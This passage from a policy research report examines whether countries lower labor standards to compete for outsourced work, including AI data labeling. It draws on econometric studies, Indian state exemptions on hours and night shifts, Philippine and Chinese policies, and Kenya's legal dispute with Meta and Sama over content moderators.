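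However, better pay did not bring collective rights. ILO officials visited 15 countries and found very few organized workers in either kind of firm. None of the firms they interviewed gave the absence of unions as a reason to invest, though several said they would not want their own workers to unionize. Firms would probably be reluctant to tell the ILO that they invested to avoid unions. More convincingly, countries with established unions in their zones did not seem to have lost investment.

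The Philippines is the ILO's best example. The country had over 580 strikes in 1986, and foreign firms began to pull out. In the Bataan zone, employment fell from 21,729 in 1984 to 14,101 in 1993. The government responded by promoting councils of workers and managers, and a 1995 law required zone employers to offer conditions at least as good as those in the national labor code. Firms came back, and by the late 1990s Bataan had 24,381 workers and 24 unions.

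The zone's recovery suggests that investors were deterred more by the conflict than by the unions, although a single zone could have recovered for other reasons. Some private zones in the Philippines seem to have illegally kept unions out.

### Whether countries follow their rivals

Researchers have tested whether competition lowers labor standards in whole countries by checking whether one country's standards fall when its rivals' do. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, found this pattern across 135 countries over 17 years. Their 2011 working paper, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and estimates how large the effect might be.

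The working paper uses a yearly score for each country, which the political scientists Mosley and Uno built from 37 kinds of violation, such as limits on the right to strike. A higher score means better protection. Davies and Vadlamannati then estimated an equation of this form:

own score = 0.41 × (weighted average of other countries' scores) + other influences

Larger economies count for more in the average, on the assumption that governments watch them more closely. The equation also includes income, trade, democracy and the country's own score the year before. If every other country's score drops by one point, the equation predicts a drop of 0.41 points at home. A drop of 2.4 points elsewhere (one standard deviation) goes with a drop of almost one point at home, or 3.8 percent of the average score.

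Because 0.41 is less than one, a race of this kind would slow down. If all countries cut their scores by one point, their reactions to each other would lower scores by another 0.41, then 0.17, and so on. The total drop would approach 1.7 points, ignoring any carryover between years.

The effect was clearer in enforcement than in law. It was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak, where the predicted drop was 5.1 percent. Countries with stronger standards hardly responded to one another. In Asia, countries' standards moved in opposite directions, but this result disappeared when Davies and Vadlamannati left out China and India.

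The main weakness of this evidence is that labor rights were declining in many countries at once, so a worldwide political shift could produce the same pattern without any competition. Researchers usually account for this by comparing each country with the average for the same year, but when Davies and Vadlamannati did so, the relationship became strongly negative.

They argue that this is an artifact. The average of a country's rivals leaves out the country itself, so in any given year a country with a high score automatically has rivals with a lower average. This is fair, but it means their method can't fully separate competition from a common trend. Still, countries with weak standards and countries with strong standards had similar downward trends but quite different results, which a common trend alone would not explain.

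Olney (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, tested whether weaker labor rules attract firms, which Davies and Vadlamannati had not tested. His data cover 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1985 to 2007. He measured labor rules by an index of how hard it is to dismiss staff or hire temporary workers, and investment by the sales of American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

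In his basic estimates, a 1 percent reduction in the index goes with a 0.2 percent increase in total sales and a 0.8 percent increase in sales back to the United States. A subsidiary that serves French customers has good reason to stay in or near France, but one that produces for Americans could be almost anywhere. Labor-intensive industries, including professional services, responded strongly to the rules, while food and chemical manufacturers did not.

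Olney also found that when other countries' average protection fell by 1 percent, a country reduced its own by 1.1 to 1.8 percent, depending on how he weighted the others. These figures seem too large. If every country kept cutting by more than its rivals had, protection would collapse, but the average index, on a scale from zero to six, fell only from 2.45 to 2.04 in 22 years.

Part of the estimate probably reflects a general move toward looser hiring and firing rules. Olney tried to remove this trend by using only changes that he could trace to each country's governing party and union membership, and the effect remained. But union membership was falling in many of these countries at the same time, so the trend may still affect the estimate. His results also turn negative with controls for each year, though they stay positive with controls for each five-year period.

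Foreign investment and trade may also affect labor rights differently. Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*, used their index to study 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. They found better collective rights where foreign investment was higher, and worse rights where countries depended more on trade. One possible reason is that a company with its own factory abroad has money and a reputation at stake there, while a company that buys from independent suppliers can switch. The main weakness is that investors may instead prefer countries where rights are already good.

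A country's labor standards could also depend on who buys its exports. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) found that a country's labor rights depend less on how much it trades than on the labor rights of its trading partners.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) later challenged the claim about trade in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*. They argue that earlier researchers identified rivals too crudely. A large economy that exports oil, for example, is not much of a rival to Bangladesh. They instead defined rivals by what countries export and how much, and looked only at cases where the rivals' standards had gotten worse. Their analysis covered 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and, with a different measure of labor rights, 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

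In both samples, the effect of rivals' standards was statistically indistinguishable from zero. There was also no sign of regulatory chill in a test of whether countries improve their standards once their rivals do. However, the analysis covers trade in goods, not competition for investment.

Most of these studies measure collective rights. Janz and Messerschmidt note that other researchers consider indexes of these rights largely unsuitable for measuring working conditions in general. Pay or safety could improve while union rights got worse, or the reverse.

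Governments may also imitate one another for reasons other than competition. *Labour rights in special economic zones* (Cotula and Mouan, 2021) describes waves of zone legislation in which countries borrowed from each other's laws. Two countries could have the same exemption because their officials copied the same model.

The evidence for a general race to the bottom is therefore weak, but there is better evidence for the narrower claim that the most mobile investment responds most to labor rules.

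### What applies to data work

The customs benefits of zones matter little for data work, because labels cross borders duty-free, though some countries have extended zone privileges to office work. The absence of duties also removes one reason for factories to stay where they were. The ILO found that zone investors' two main considerations were access to export markets and workers' skills. The North American trade agreement of 1994, for instance, drew investment to Mexico, much of it from the Caribbean. Few trade rules tie labeling to a particular country, so wages and skills probably matter more to where it goes.

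Olney's finding about mobile investment probably applies to data work too, at least in direction. A vendor in Nairobi that sends labels to California is in the same position as a subsidiary that produces for the American market. But AI clients usually buy from vendors, so the link between foreign investment and better labor rights is a weak reason for optimism about data work.

Bangladesh's exemption has no close equivalent on crowdwork platforms. Governments can leave self-employed platform workers unprotected by doing nothing, whereas they had to publish a notice to exempt a zone factory from their labor law, and the ILO could criticize that notice. Outsourcing firms are more like zone factories because they have employees.

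The ILO's contrast between price and quality also partly fits data work. Drawing boxes around cars is closer to sewing shirts, and giving expert feedback is closer to making electronics. But an electronics maker can test a circuit board for defects. There is often no such test for preference labels, so a client has less reason to pay for working conditions that might prevent mistakes.

The results of studies of data workers' pay, like those of the zone studies, depend on which jobs the researcher chooses for comparison. A data job may look good next to informal work but ordinary next to other office jobs. In countries where nearly all data work serves foreign clients, there may be no domestic labeling firms to compare with, just as some industries existed only inside zones.

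The biggest difference between export zones and data labeling is probably how quickly the work can leave. Bataan lost about a third of its jobs over nine years, which gave the Philippine government time to change its approach and win firms back. A labeling contract can end within weeks, so a host country that raised its standards might lose the work before learning whether clients would accept the higher cost.

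## What India, the Philippines and China offer to attract outsourced work

India and the Philippines had large outsourcing industries long before AI companies needed labels, and China is now building a labeling industry. In each country, regions compete for office work under the same national labor law. Comparing regions that treat workers differently therefore helps to separate the effect of competition from that of weak law. This is harder in India, where states also pass their own labor laws.

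Few Indian rules mention data labeling. The rules usually refer to information technology (IT) and IT-enabled services, a category that includes BPO firms and so probably covers most annotation offices.

### Exemptions for Indian technology firms

India's Industrial Employment (Standing Orders) Act of 1946 required employers with 100 or more workers to define conditions of employment and tell workers about them, as The Tribune's *IT industry exempted from Industrial Employment Act* explains. These standing orders cover matters such as shifts, leave and grounds for dismissal. Karnataka, the southern state whose capital is Bengaluru, has exempted technology and outsourcing firms from the act for most of the industry's history. NewsClick's *Exemption From Industrial Employment Act* (2019) describes 20 years of exemptions, renewed every five years.

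Unnamed sources in South First's *Investments over welfare?* (2024) said that the state first granted the exemption solely to attract investment, and that companies might lose interest if the laws were strict. Priyank Kharge, the state's IT minister, cited the number of jobs in the industry and called competition "fierce," though he may have meant competition between companies rather than between states.

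Karnataka announced in December 2023 that it might withdraw the exemption, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The exemption expired in May 2024, but the state renewed it in June for another five years, on four conditions listed by Deccan Herald (2024). Each firm must have a committee on sexual harassment and a grievance committee with equal numbers from management and staff. It must also report dismissals and other disciplinary action to labor officials, and answer those officials' questions about working conditions.

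Lawyers and unions disagree about how much workers lose under the exemption. DLA Piper expected that ending it would change little of substance, because other laws already required many of the same practices. The Karnataka State IT/ITeS Employees Union (KITU) told The Wire that companies were ignoring the exemption's conditions and that almost 50 disputes from the previous two or three years were still pending at the labor department. That number may be small for a workforce of about two million because KITU had only about 10,000 members and other workers may not have known how to file a complaint. A second union told South First that technology companies don't let labor officials into their offices, which, if true, matters more than the exemption.

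In November 2025, the northern state of Haryana adopted almost the same exemption. The notice from the Haryana Labour Department (2025) lists similar industries, from animation to BPO, and repeats Karnataka's four conditions nearly word for word. Haryana clearly followed Karnataka, although officials may simply have borrowed a ready-made text. The notice appeared on November 20, and its last sentence gives the national code priority. India's new national labor codes took effect the next day, so the exemption lasted about a day.

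The national code weakened this protection more widely by requiring standing orders only from employers with at least 300 workers. Many medium-sized offices therefore no longer need an exemption in any state. The law firm JSA (2024) had left open how the codes would affect Karnataka's exemption.

### Longer working days

Protest had more effect on working hours. In 2024, Karnataka considered allowing 14-hour days in the technology industry. The state's labor minister said the industry had proposed the change and ministers were under pressure to approve it, the British Safety Council reports. KITU feared that companies would replace three daily shifts with two and cut a third of their staff. The cabinet put the plan on hold after employees and unions objected, according to NDTV's *Understanding Karnataka's Proposal For 14-Hour Workday*.

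A milder draft in June 2025 would have raised the normal working day from nine hours to ten, and the daily maximum with overtime from ten hours to twelve, while keeping the normal week at 48 hours. A 23-year-old data annotator told Deccan Herald (2025) that she could manage her current hours but was not sure about longer ones, because she already commuted over an hour and a half each way. KITU campaigned against the draft for about six weeks in IT parks and outside company offices. The state then withdrew it, as South First's *Karnataka drops plans to increase IT sector work hours after union-led protests* (2025) reported.

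Other states, including Haryana and Gujarat, went ahead with similar changes. *Haryana increases daily working hours, and enhances penalty provisions* (Das, Varughese and Sucharita, 2026) describes Haryana's new law, and Mondaq, a legal news site, covers Gujarat's.

| State | Normal working day | Overtime allowed per quarter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka | 9 to 10 hours | 50 to 144 hours | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
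| Haryana | 9 to 10 hours | 50 to 156 hours | In force from November 2025 |
| Gujarat | 9 to 10 hours | 125 to 144 hours | Enacted in 2026 |

Haryana's new overtime limit permits a 60-hour week all year, 12 hours more than the normal 48. Delhi raised its overtime limit from 150 hours a year to 144 hours a quarter, or 576 a year, according to DLA Piper's *Delhi enhances operational flexibility for establishments*.

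These laws also added some protections for workers. Haryana allowed longer working hours, but it made appointment letters compulsory, which gives workers better proof that they are employees. It also raised the fine for a first offense from at most 100 rupees, little more than a dollar, to between 3,000 and 10,000 rupees.

Karnataka's labor department defended its failed draft for a longer workday by saying that the national government had told states to change their limits on working hours, and that Chhattisgarh, Gujarat, Maharashtra, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand had already done so. The News Minute's *Karnataka proposes longer workday and more overtime, unions call it ‘slavery’* quotes this defense, and Fox Mandal's *Push to Extend Working Hours in Karnataka Sparks Controversy* adds that Andhra Pradesh's cabinet had recently approved a ten-hour day. The other states' changes are consistent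 with competition between states, but the national government's instruction would also explain them.

The details suggest national direction more than states reacting to one another. The same limit of 144 hours a quarter appears in Karnataka, Gujarat and Delhi, which suggests a common template. CSIS's *States Weekly* (2025) lists changes to labor rules in Gujarat, Madhya Pradesh, Telangana and Goa in a single July issue. If the states had only been reacting to one another, their changes would probably have been more spread out. The national government may have been responding to competition from other countries, but its advisory, as South First describes it, mentioned only evolving industrial needs.

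Telangana, whose capital Hyderabad competes with Bengaluru for technology firms, is a clearer case of favoring an industry that can leave. According to JSA's *Unlocking operational flexibility for technology companies in Telangana* (2024), technology firms can exceed the state's eight-hour day and its limit of six overtime hours a week. They must pay double for time beyond 48 hours a week and give everyone a weekly day off. This exemption dates from 2013, when Telangana was still part of Andhra Pradesh, and the state renewed it in 2024 until May 2028. Other commercial establishments did not get similar relief on working hours until 2025, Mondaq reports.

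### Women on night shifts

Night shifts matter to outsourcing because an American client's working day falls during the Indian night. Karnataka once restricted night work by women but let technology firms employ women who were willing to do it. The firms needed approval from a labor official and at least five women on each shift, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva. The exemption gave employers more freedom and women access to jobs they could not otherwise have taken, so it is hard to call it simply a lower standard.

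Karnataka later allowed shops and offices in general to employ willing women at night, subject to a long list of safeguards. In August 2026, the legislature removed eight of them through *The Karnataka Shops and Commercial Establishments (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (Karnataka Legislative Council, 2026). Employers no longer have to screen drivers, keep women's phone numbers private or plan routes so that no woman is the first picked up or the last dropped off. They must still get each woman's written consent and provide free transport with satellite tracking, security guards and separate rest rooms.

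The same bill removed prison as a penalty for breaking the rules on night work. The minimum fine is now 10,000 rupees, and an employer can settle a first offense for half the fine. At 2023 pay levels, 5,000 rupees is about a week's wages for one full-time annotator, which is unlikely to deter a large vendor.

After the change took effect in September, a union asked the state to restore the safeguards, Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka Amends Shops Act, Drops Certain Night-Shift Safeguards For Women Employees* (2026) reported. The labor department answered that safeguards remained under the state's workplace safety rules, according to IBC World News' *Women’s night-shift safety covered under OSH Rules* (2026). But Fox Mandal's *Karnataka’s S&E Amendment Bill* (2026) found no direct equivalent for driver screening, route planning or vehicle checks in the national safety code or its rules.

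Telangana's exemption still requires almost all the safeguards that Karnataka dropped, so Karnataka was not matching its neighbor. The bill's stated aims were to avoid duplicate registration and make business easier, though Karnataka could have been trying to undercut Telangana. The evidence of pressure from industry is stronger than the evidence of pressure from rival states, because Nasscom, the industry association, had asked states to let the national code override their own laws on women's night work and working hours.

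Karnataka's bill also forbade employers to keep workers' original certificates. The Wire had described technology companies holding new recruits' certificates for two or three years, which made it hard for them to leave. For a young annotator who wants a better job, this ban may matter more than the safeguards she lost, if it is enforced.

### New rights that take time to arrive

India's national labor codes promise more social security, including for platform workers. They took effect in November 2025, but a year later only three states had issued and begun enforcing their own rules, according to Hindustan Times' *One year since labour reforms introduced, only 3 states notify, enforce rules* (2026). Business Standard's *Labour codes' first year marked by state-level delays, regulatory gaps* (2026) reports that delays in social security schemes were limiting what workers received. Slow administration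 is as plausible an explanation for these delays as competition for outsourced work.

Karnataka went further than the national codes with its own welfare law for platform workers. IBC World News' *High Court grants interim relief to platforms* (2026) reported in July that the state's High Court had granted interim protection to platforms challenging the law's constitutionality. The law would mainly benefit drivers and couriers, and it is unclear whether it covers people who label data online. Still, the state would hardly have passed it if it were only trying to please employers that could move elsewhere.

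Karnataka also revised its minimum wages in May 2026. Official circulars then told government departments and local authorities to delay paying the new rates to outsourced and contract workers. Siddesh (2026) reports in *Karnataka HC stays circulars deferring revised minimum wages for outsourced, contract workers* that the High Court suspended those circulars. Here the government was trying to save money as an employer, even though it had no foreign client to lose.

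Governments in India also spend public money to attract outsourced work. An earlier national scheme paid up to 100,000 rupees per seat toward outsourcing offices outside the biggest cities. The IndiaAI Mission, a current national program, funds labs that teach data annotation in smaller cities.

### Tax breaks and wage boards in the Philippines

The Philippines competes mainly by offering tax breaks. Under its Special Economic Zone Act of 1995, the government can declare a single office building an economic zone. A call center in a Manila office building can then get tax breaks similar to those of a factory in an industrial estate. National labor law still applies in these zones.

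The Philippines had tied outsourcing firms' tax breaks to their buildings, which became a problem when staff began working from home during the pandemic. In 2022 the government told firms to return to their offices or lose the tax breaks. After the industry objected, the government let firms keep both the tax breaks and home working by moving their registration to another agency, the Board of Investments. A 2024 law, CREATE MORE, lets firms that remain in economic zones have up to half their staff work from home. The government made these concessions without having to cut wages or lengthen hours.

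Philippine law lets regions compete on pay. Since 1989, regional boards of officials, employers and workers have set minimum wages, which are higher in Manila than in poorer provinces. A vendor can therefore legally cut its wage bill by opening its next office in a lower-wage region. Teerakowitkajorn (2025), in *AI Labor in Asia*, quotes call-center and data workers who blamed the regional boards, along with contract work, for making Filipino labor cheap. They demanded the resignation of the head of the national wage commission, who had called them "just minimum wage earners." Their complaint is plausible, but regional minimums also reflect local living costs, and the boards set them for shops and factories as well as outsourcing offices.

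Workers who want to raise pay above the minimum have difficulty organizing. To register, an independent union must sign up a fifth of the employees in its bargaining unit, which is hard where contracts are short and staff turnover is high. Teerakowitkajorn draws on a report about data workers in Asia by the Tech Global Institute, a policy research group. The report describes confidentiality agreements that silence workers, blacklists for those who complain, and layers of subcontractors that make it hard to tell who is responsible. Vague job titles such as "partner" can also make a worker's rights unclear.

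Most of these rules don't cover freelancers. Minimum wages protect employees, and the permission to work from home applies to the staff of registered firms. Someone in Manila employed by a BPO firm to label images at home would get a minimum wage and social insurance, but someone doing the same work through a platform such as Upwork or Remotasks would get neither.

### China's labeling bases

China named its first seven data-labeling bases in 2024, including Chengdu, Hefei and Datong. The national target is for the industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year through 2027. Host cities typically add their own support, such as cheap premises or training. Minimum wages vary by locality, as they do in the Philippines, so a company can seek both a subsidy and a cheaper workforce without leaving China.

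Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia for *An AI job boom?*, which describes much worse conditions than a high-tech industry policy would suggest. Most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects, and normally received as little as A$6 (about US$4) a day. They had no employment contracts because the platforms classified them as "users." Chinese platforms often paid only after work passed a check, so workers could earn nothing for hours of work.

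The figures can't be taken as typical of China because they come from so few interviews in two countries, and the workers may not have been in the official bases. Workers in China could not use American platforms, and those who tried to get around the block risked losing their accounts, so they were competing mainly with one another. Their low pay is easier to explain by weak bargaining power and the lack of employee status than by competition from workers in India or Kenya.

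Some local governments also help companies find workers. Yang reports that companies with high turnover had begun recruiting through local schemes for disabled people, who were less likely to quit because they had few other options. These schemes can provide welcome work, but they can also let companies keep experienced labelers without raising pay, so that public support partly replaces better wages.

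### How the pay compares

Traditional outsourcing jobs have usually paid well by local standards. *Offshoring and Working Conditions in Remote Work*, a 2010 ILO study, found that Indian BPO workers earned nearly double the average in other industries, and that Filipino BPO workers earned about 50% more than people of the same age in other industries. Night work and stress were common in these jobs. The workers mostly handled calls and back-office tasks, so their pay is only a rough guide to what annotators earn.

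The evidence on annotators comes mostly from individual workers and employers. The founder of the Indian vendor Tika Data told Context in 2023 that a monthly salary of 15,000 to 25,000 rupees ($183 to $305) was very good for a village. He has an interest in saying so, but he also said that women there had few other opportunities. The same salary would look much less attractive in Bengaluru.

Platform work can pay more, but much less reliably. Dinesh Raj, an engineering graduate in the southern city of Salem, told Context that he earned $10 to $30 a day on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Over 22 days, that would be $220 to $660, which compares well with Tika Data's salaries. However, he worked at night, when American clients posted more tasks, and clients might approve only two of every ten tasks he completed. Some Indian women had to buy an account on the grey market before they could earn anything.

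In the Philippines, John Anthony Abayari started as an annotator in 2019 on 12,000 pesos a month and was earning about 40,000 as a freelancer by early 2023. That was more than two and a half times Manila's minimum wage, which was then 570 pesos a day, or about 14,800 pesos for 26 working days. He lived outside Manila, where the minimum was lower. Even so, he said he would take another job if he got the chance, because the work was tedious.

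Many people are better off with these jobs than without them when the pay is above the local norm, which makes it less likely that host governments are sacrificing workers to win contracts. But a race to the bottom is still possible, because a government that values well-paid jobs has more to lose if the client leaves and may be more willing to relax rules on working hours or dismissal.

### Whether rival hosts were the cause

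As the outsourcing industry grew, several Indian states weakened protections by raising the legal limits on daily hours or overtime. Karnataka's exemption from standing orders stayed in place for about 25 years. The Philippines mainly changed its tax rules. Yang's interviews suggest that many Chinese data workers had few protections to begin with.

Rivalry best explains the concessions aimed specifically at firms that can relocate, especially Karnataka's standing-orders exemption and Telangana's early relief on working hours. It explains the recent Indian laws on working hours less well, because they also cover shops and local offices that can't move to another state. A government that only wanted to keep its outsourcing firms could have offered them a narrower exemption, as Telangana did.

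Karnataka's refusal to lengthen the working day also shows that a host can keep its labor standards when its rivals loosen theirs. The simpler of two explanations is that Karnataka has an active union. The other is that its technology industry is unusually large, with about 2.2 million workers by South First's count, and large hosts have less to gain from undercutting small ones. To find out whether the state lost any work by refusing, researchers would need to compare new outsourcing jobs in Karnataka and Haryana since the two states' rules diverged in November 2025.

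## Kenya's dispute with Meta and Sama

In December 2024, Kenya's president told an audience that the outsourcing firm Sama had been about to move to Uganda because of lawsuits, and that the law would protect it in future. Indian officials seldom named the rival they were worried about when their states loosened labor rules. The president's statement makes Kenya the best-documented case of an exit threat in data work, meaning a client's or vendor's stated or implied readiness to move work elsewhere.

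Meta, the owner of Facebook, first hired Sama in 2017 to label data for training AI. Sama took on about 1,500 people, and within two years its Nairobi office was also moderating content, according to Criddle and Murgia's *Kenya* (2023), a Financial Times article. The dispute began among the moderators, but most of the jobs Nairobi lost were in AI data work.

### Daniel Motaung's lawsuit

Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, moved to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* summarizes his case. He alleged that Sama advertised the jobs under titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants that they would see disturbing material. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. Sama fired him soon after he tried to form a union.

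Sama said it had dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues, and accused him of putting its relationship with Meta at "great risk." So the fear of losing a client was part of the dispute years before any politician mentioned Uganda.

In May 2022 Motaung sued both companies in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. He alleged forced labor, human trafficking, irregular pay and union busting, all of which Sama denied. He asked for compensation for current and former staff and an independent audit of the Nairobi office. He also asked that outsourced moderators get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees, which would remove much of the saving from outsourcing. Earlier that year, TIME had found that some moderators earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub*.

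Meta answered that it had never employed Motaung and was not registered in Kenya, so Kenyan courts could not hear a case against it. His lawyers argued that Sama had acted as Meta's agent. Sama's staff worked in Facebook's internal systems, and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements.

In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. According to *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026), one argument that persuaded him was that Meta offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue from them. Sending the moderation work to another country would not have changed that.

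### The 2023 dismissals

By then Sama had stopped moderating for Meta. In January 2023 it announced that it would close the moderation hub and cut about 200 jobs, which left several foreign employees without work permits. Meta's moderation work stayed in Nairobi at first. Majorel, a Luxembourg-based outsourcing firm, took over the contract there, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*.

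Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supported the moderators in court, told TIME that base pay at Majorel looked to be about half of Sama's. Foxglove was relying on workers' reports, and Majorel did not comment. If the reports were right, Meta could get cheaper labor by switching vendors within one city, without any help from a rival government.

In March 2023 a group of former moderators filed a second lawsuit. Reports of their number range from 183 to 187, probably because more joined over time. They said they had lost their jobs for trying to organize a union, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. None of those who applied to Majorel got an interview.

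On June 2, Judge Byram Ongaya issued interim orders requiring Sama to keep paying the moderators and halt the redundancies, and requiring Meta to provide them with medical and psychiatric care. The orders protected 260 jobs, according to NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the "true employer" of 260 moderators*. Ongaya treated Meta as the moderators' true employer, partly because they reviewed posts with Facebook's software. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) called this probably the first ruling of its kind in the world.

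The orders were hard to enforce. In August, Meta agreed to mediation under Kenya's former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, but the talks collapsed in October. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, accused the companies of buying time. The moderators asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for failing to pay them. A judge refused in December, finding that Meta had used lawful measures throughout, as JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023) reported.

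Meta had appealed in both cases, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear the claims against it over Motaung's treatment and the moderators' dismissals. The judges did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

The amount at stake for Meta is unclear. Newsday reported that the second group claimed $1.6 billion, but Nothias connects a figure of 1.6 billion to a different lawsuit, which seeks a fund for victims of hateful content during Ethiopia's civil war.

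Both moderators' cases were still unresolved in February 2026, when the labor court postponed its rulings and delayed the trial, according to Capital News' *Kenya* (2026). In late April the court ruled in favor of 187 former moderators, according to a summary by Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The ruling probably did not end the dispute, since Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) describes The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organization whose executive director is Mutemi, still demanding compensation for affected workers in November.

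### Moderation moves to Ghana

Meta's moderation work eventually moved to Ghana, according to a media investigation cited in SOMO's *Kenya*, part of a series on lobbying by technology companies. SOMO treats the move as proof that the threat to pull jobs was real, but doesn't say when the work moved, how many jobs were involved or whether the lawsuits were the reason.

The move is still informative, because moderation that requires local languages should be hard to relocate. But some of Sama's Nairobi staff, including Motaung, came from other African countries, and a vendor that can bring speakers of many languages to Nairobi can also bring them to a city in Ghana. Scarce language skills may therefore protect the workers who have them but not the country that hosts the office.

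### President Ruto's promise

In November 2024, two months after the appeal ruling, the Kenyan government proposed the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, who drafted the bill, wrote that BPO companies wanted the change if Kenya was to reach its potential. He called it "their ask to us as a country." A government factsheet said the new liability rules responded to the needs of companies that wanted to set up call centers or outsourcing offices.

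President William Ruto was more specific at a town hall meeting that December. He looked for Sama's representative in the audience and said that lawsuits had caused the company real trouble and that it had been "about to relocate most of their operations to Uganda." He then announced that the law had changed, so that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter." In fact, neither house of parliament had passed the bill. Ruto also presented the bill as a way to make Kenya as attractive to outsourcing firms as India or the Philippines, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025).

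A head of state named the company, the rival country and the grievance, and linked all three to a change in the law. Researchers rarely get such direct evidence of motive, and those who study export zones have to infer it from statistics.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, Ruto was describing Sama's plans second-hand, and a politician who wants to pass an unpopular bill has reason to make a threat sound serious. Second, the threat he described came from Sama, and Meta has denied advocating for the bill. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) also write in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* that the outsourcing company took its problem to the president.

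SOMO suggests that Meta may never have had to ask, because its vendors made clear that the work could go elsewhere. This is plausible but hard to test, because there would be no record if Meta said nothing.

SOMO also describes an event at which Ruto thanked Meta in front of Nick Clegg, who led its public policy work at the time, and promised to rework the legislation for outsourcing. SOMO dates the event to March 2024 but calls it an Independence Day celebration, which Kenya holds in December. If Ruto spoke in March, he was planning the change before the appeal ruling, but by December 2024 the bill already existed, so the remark would add little.

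### Two readings of the liability clause

The bill would make a BPO firm answerable for "any claim raised by an employee" about the employment contract, according to the text SOMO quotes. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that someone else had benefited from the employee's work.

On one reading, the clause helps workers, though the gain may be small. A data worker may have a contract with one company, take instructions from a second and produce labels for a third, and each can blame the others. Under the clause, the worker could always sue a company with an office and a payroll in Kenya. Motaung and the other moderators spent more than two years establishing that they could sue Meta, and a worker who sued only the vendor would avoid that delay. But the moderators could already sue Sama, so for workers like them the clause would only remove one possible defense.

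SOMO and the workers' lawyers think the bill would protect clients from liability. In SOMO's view, if the vendor is responsible for every claim, workers could sue Sama but not Meta. Mutemi told The EastAfrican, in an interview that Nation quotes, that the bill gives technology companies immunity, including those that persistently underpay and exploit workers. The wording that SOMO quotes does not rule out client liability, so a court might still hold both companies responsible. But a client's lawyers would argue that parliament chose to make only the vendor liable.

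Neither reading fits what Ruto promised, because the clause would make Sama easier rather than harder to sue. A vendor would most likely want the clause because it would make Kenya safer for the vendor's clients. The vendor could tell an AI company that any dispute with workers would involve only the vendor. In that case, Kenya would be competing for work by protecting clients from liability, without changing its rules on pay or hours.

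Who is liable matters most for costs that appear late. A moderator may need psychiatric care for years after a contract ends, when the vendor no longer earns income from it. If the client can't be sued, it has little financial reason to make the work safer, and the vendor may not have the money to pay for the care.

### The bill's progress through parliament

Workers' groups asked the Senate for a hearing in March 2025 and sent four detailed memoranda in April, Nation reports. They said the Senate ignored all of them. The bill reached its second reading in May without a committee report, and the Senate passed it on August 7. It still had to go through the National Assembly, although some coverage described it as law.

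Thirty-five workers, including content moderators and ride-hailing drivers, went to court to stop the bill. They argued that the Senate had failed to consult the public, as the constitution requires, and asked for an urgent order to keep the National Assembly from considering it. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* adds that they cited Ruto's speech and a statement by Cheruiyot. They said Cheruiyot had confirmed that technology companies threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. SOMO quotes him in milder terms, describing a request and a lost opportunity.

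The bill had still not become law in July 2026. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers were then asking the government to amend three of the bill's clauses, which they said favored foreign investors over local workers.

That month the National Assembly's majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, defended what appears to be another part of the same bill. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), he said Clause 10 would extend the legal definitions of "employee" and "employer" to remote work for outsourcing firms. This could bring some home-based data workers under employment law for the first time. But he also said such workers don't necessarily need an appointment letter, the proof of employment that Haryana made compulsory.

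The outsourcing bill still appears to be pending two years after the government introduced it. The six bills Ruto signed on November 26, 2026, all started in the National Assembly, allAfrica reports, so they did not include the outsourcing bill, which started in the Senate.

Kenyan judges had meanwhile been strengthening workers' rights. In June 2026 a court ruled that outsourced workers could join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya) reports that COTU, Kenya's trade union federation, welcomed the decision. The ruling could help data workers considerably if it lets a vendor's staff benefit from terms that a union has negotiated for the client's own employees. It would help less where the client has no employees in Kenya, which Meta argued was its own situation. *Kenya court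 says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) describes another ruling that made it harder to justify layoffs by restructuring alone.

In Kenya, the president and the Senate responded to the exit threat while the courts mostly did not, so the country did not act as the single decision-maker that the simple game between two hosts assumes. Judges don't answer to voters for lost jobs, and they were applying a constitution that already protected union rights. So far, the threat has led to a bill but has not reduced workers' legal rights.

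### Meta ends the labeling contract

After Sama stopped moderating content, it continued to label AI data for Meta, WHIO reports. Some of the data came from Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which record what the wearer sees. In February 2026, Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that workers in Nairobi had to review and label footage of people in bathrooms, sexual material, bank card details and conversations about crime (HapaKenya, 2026).

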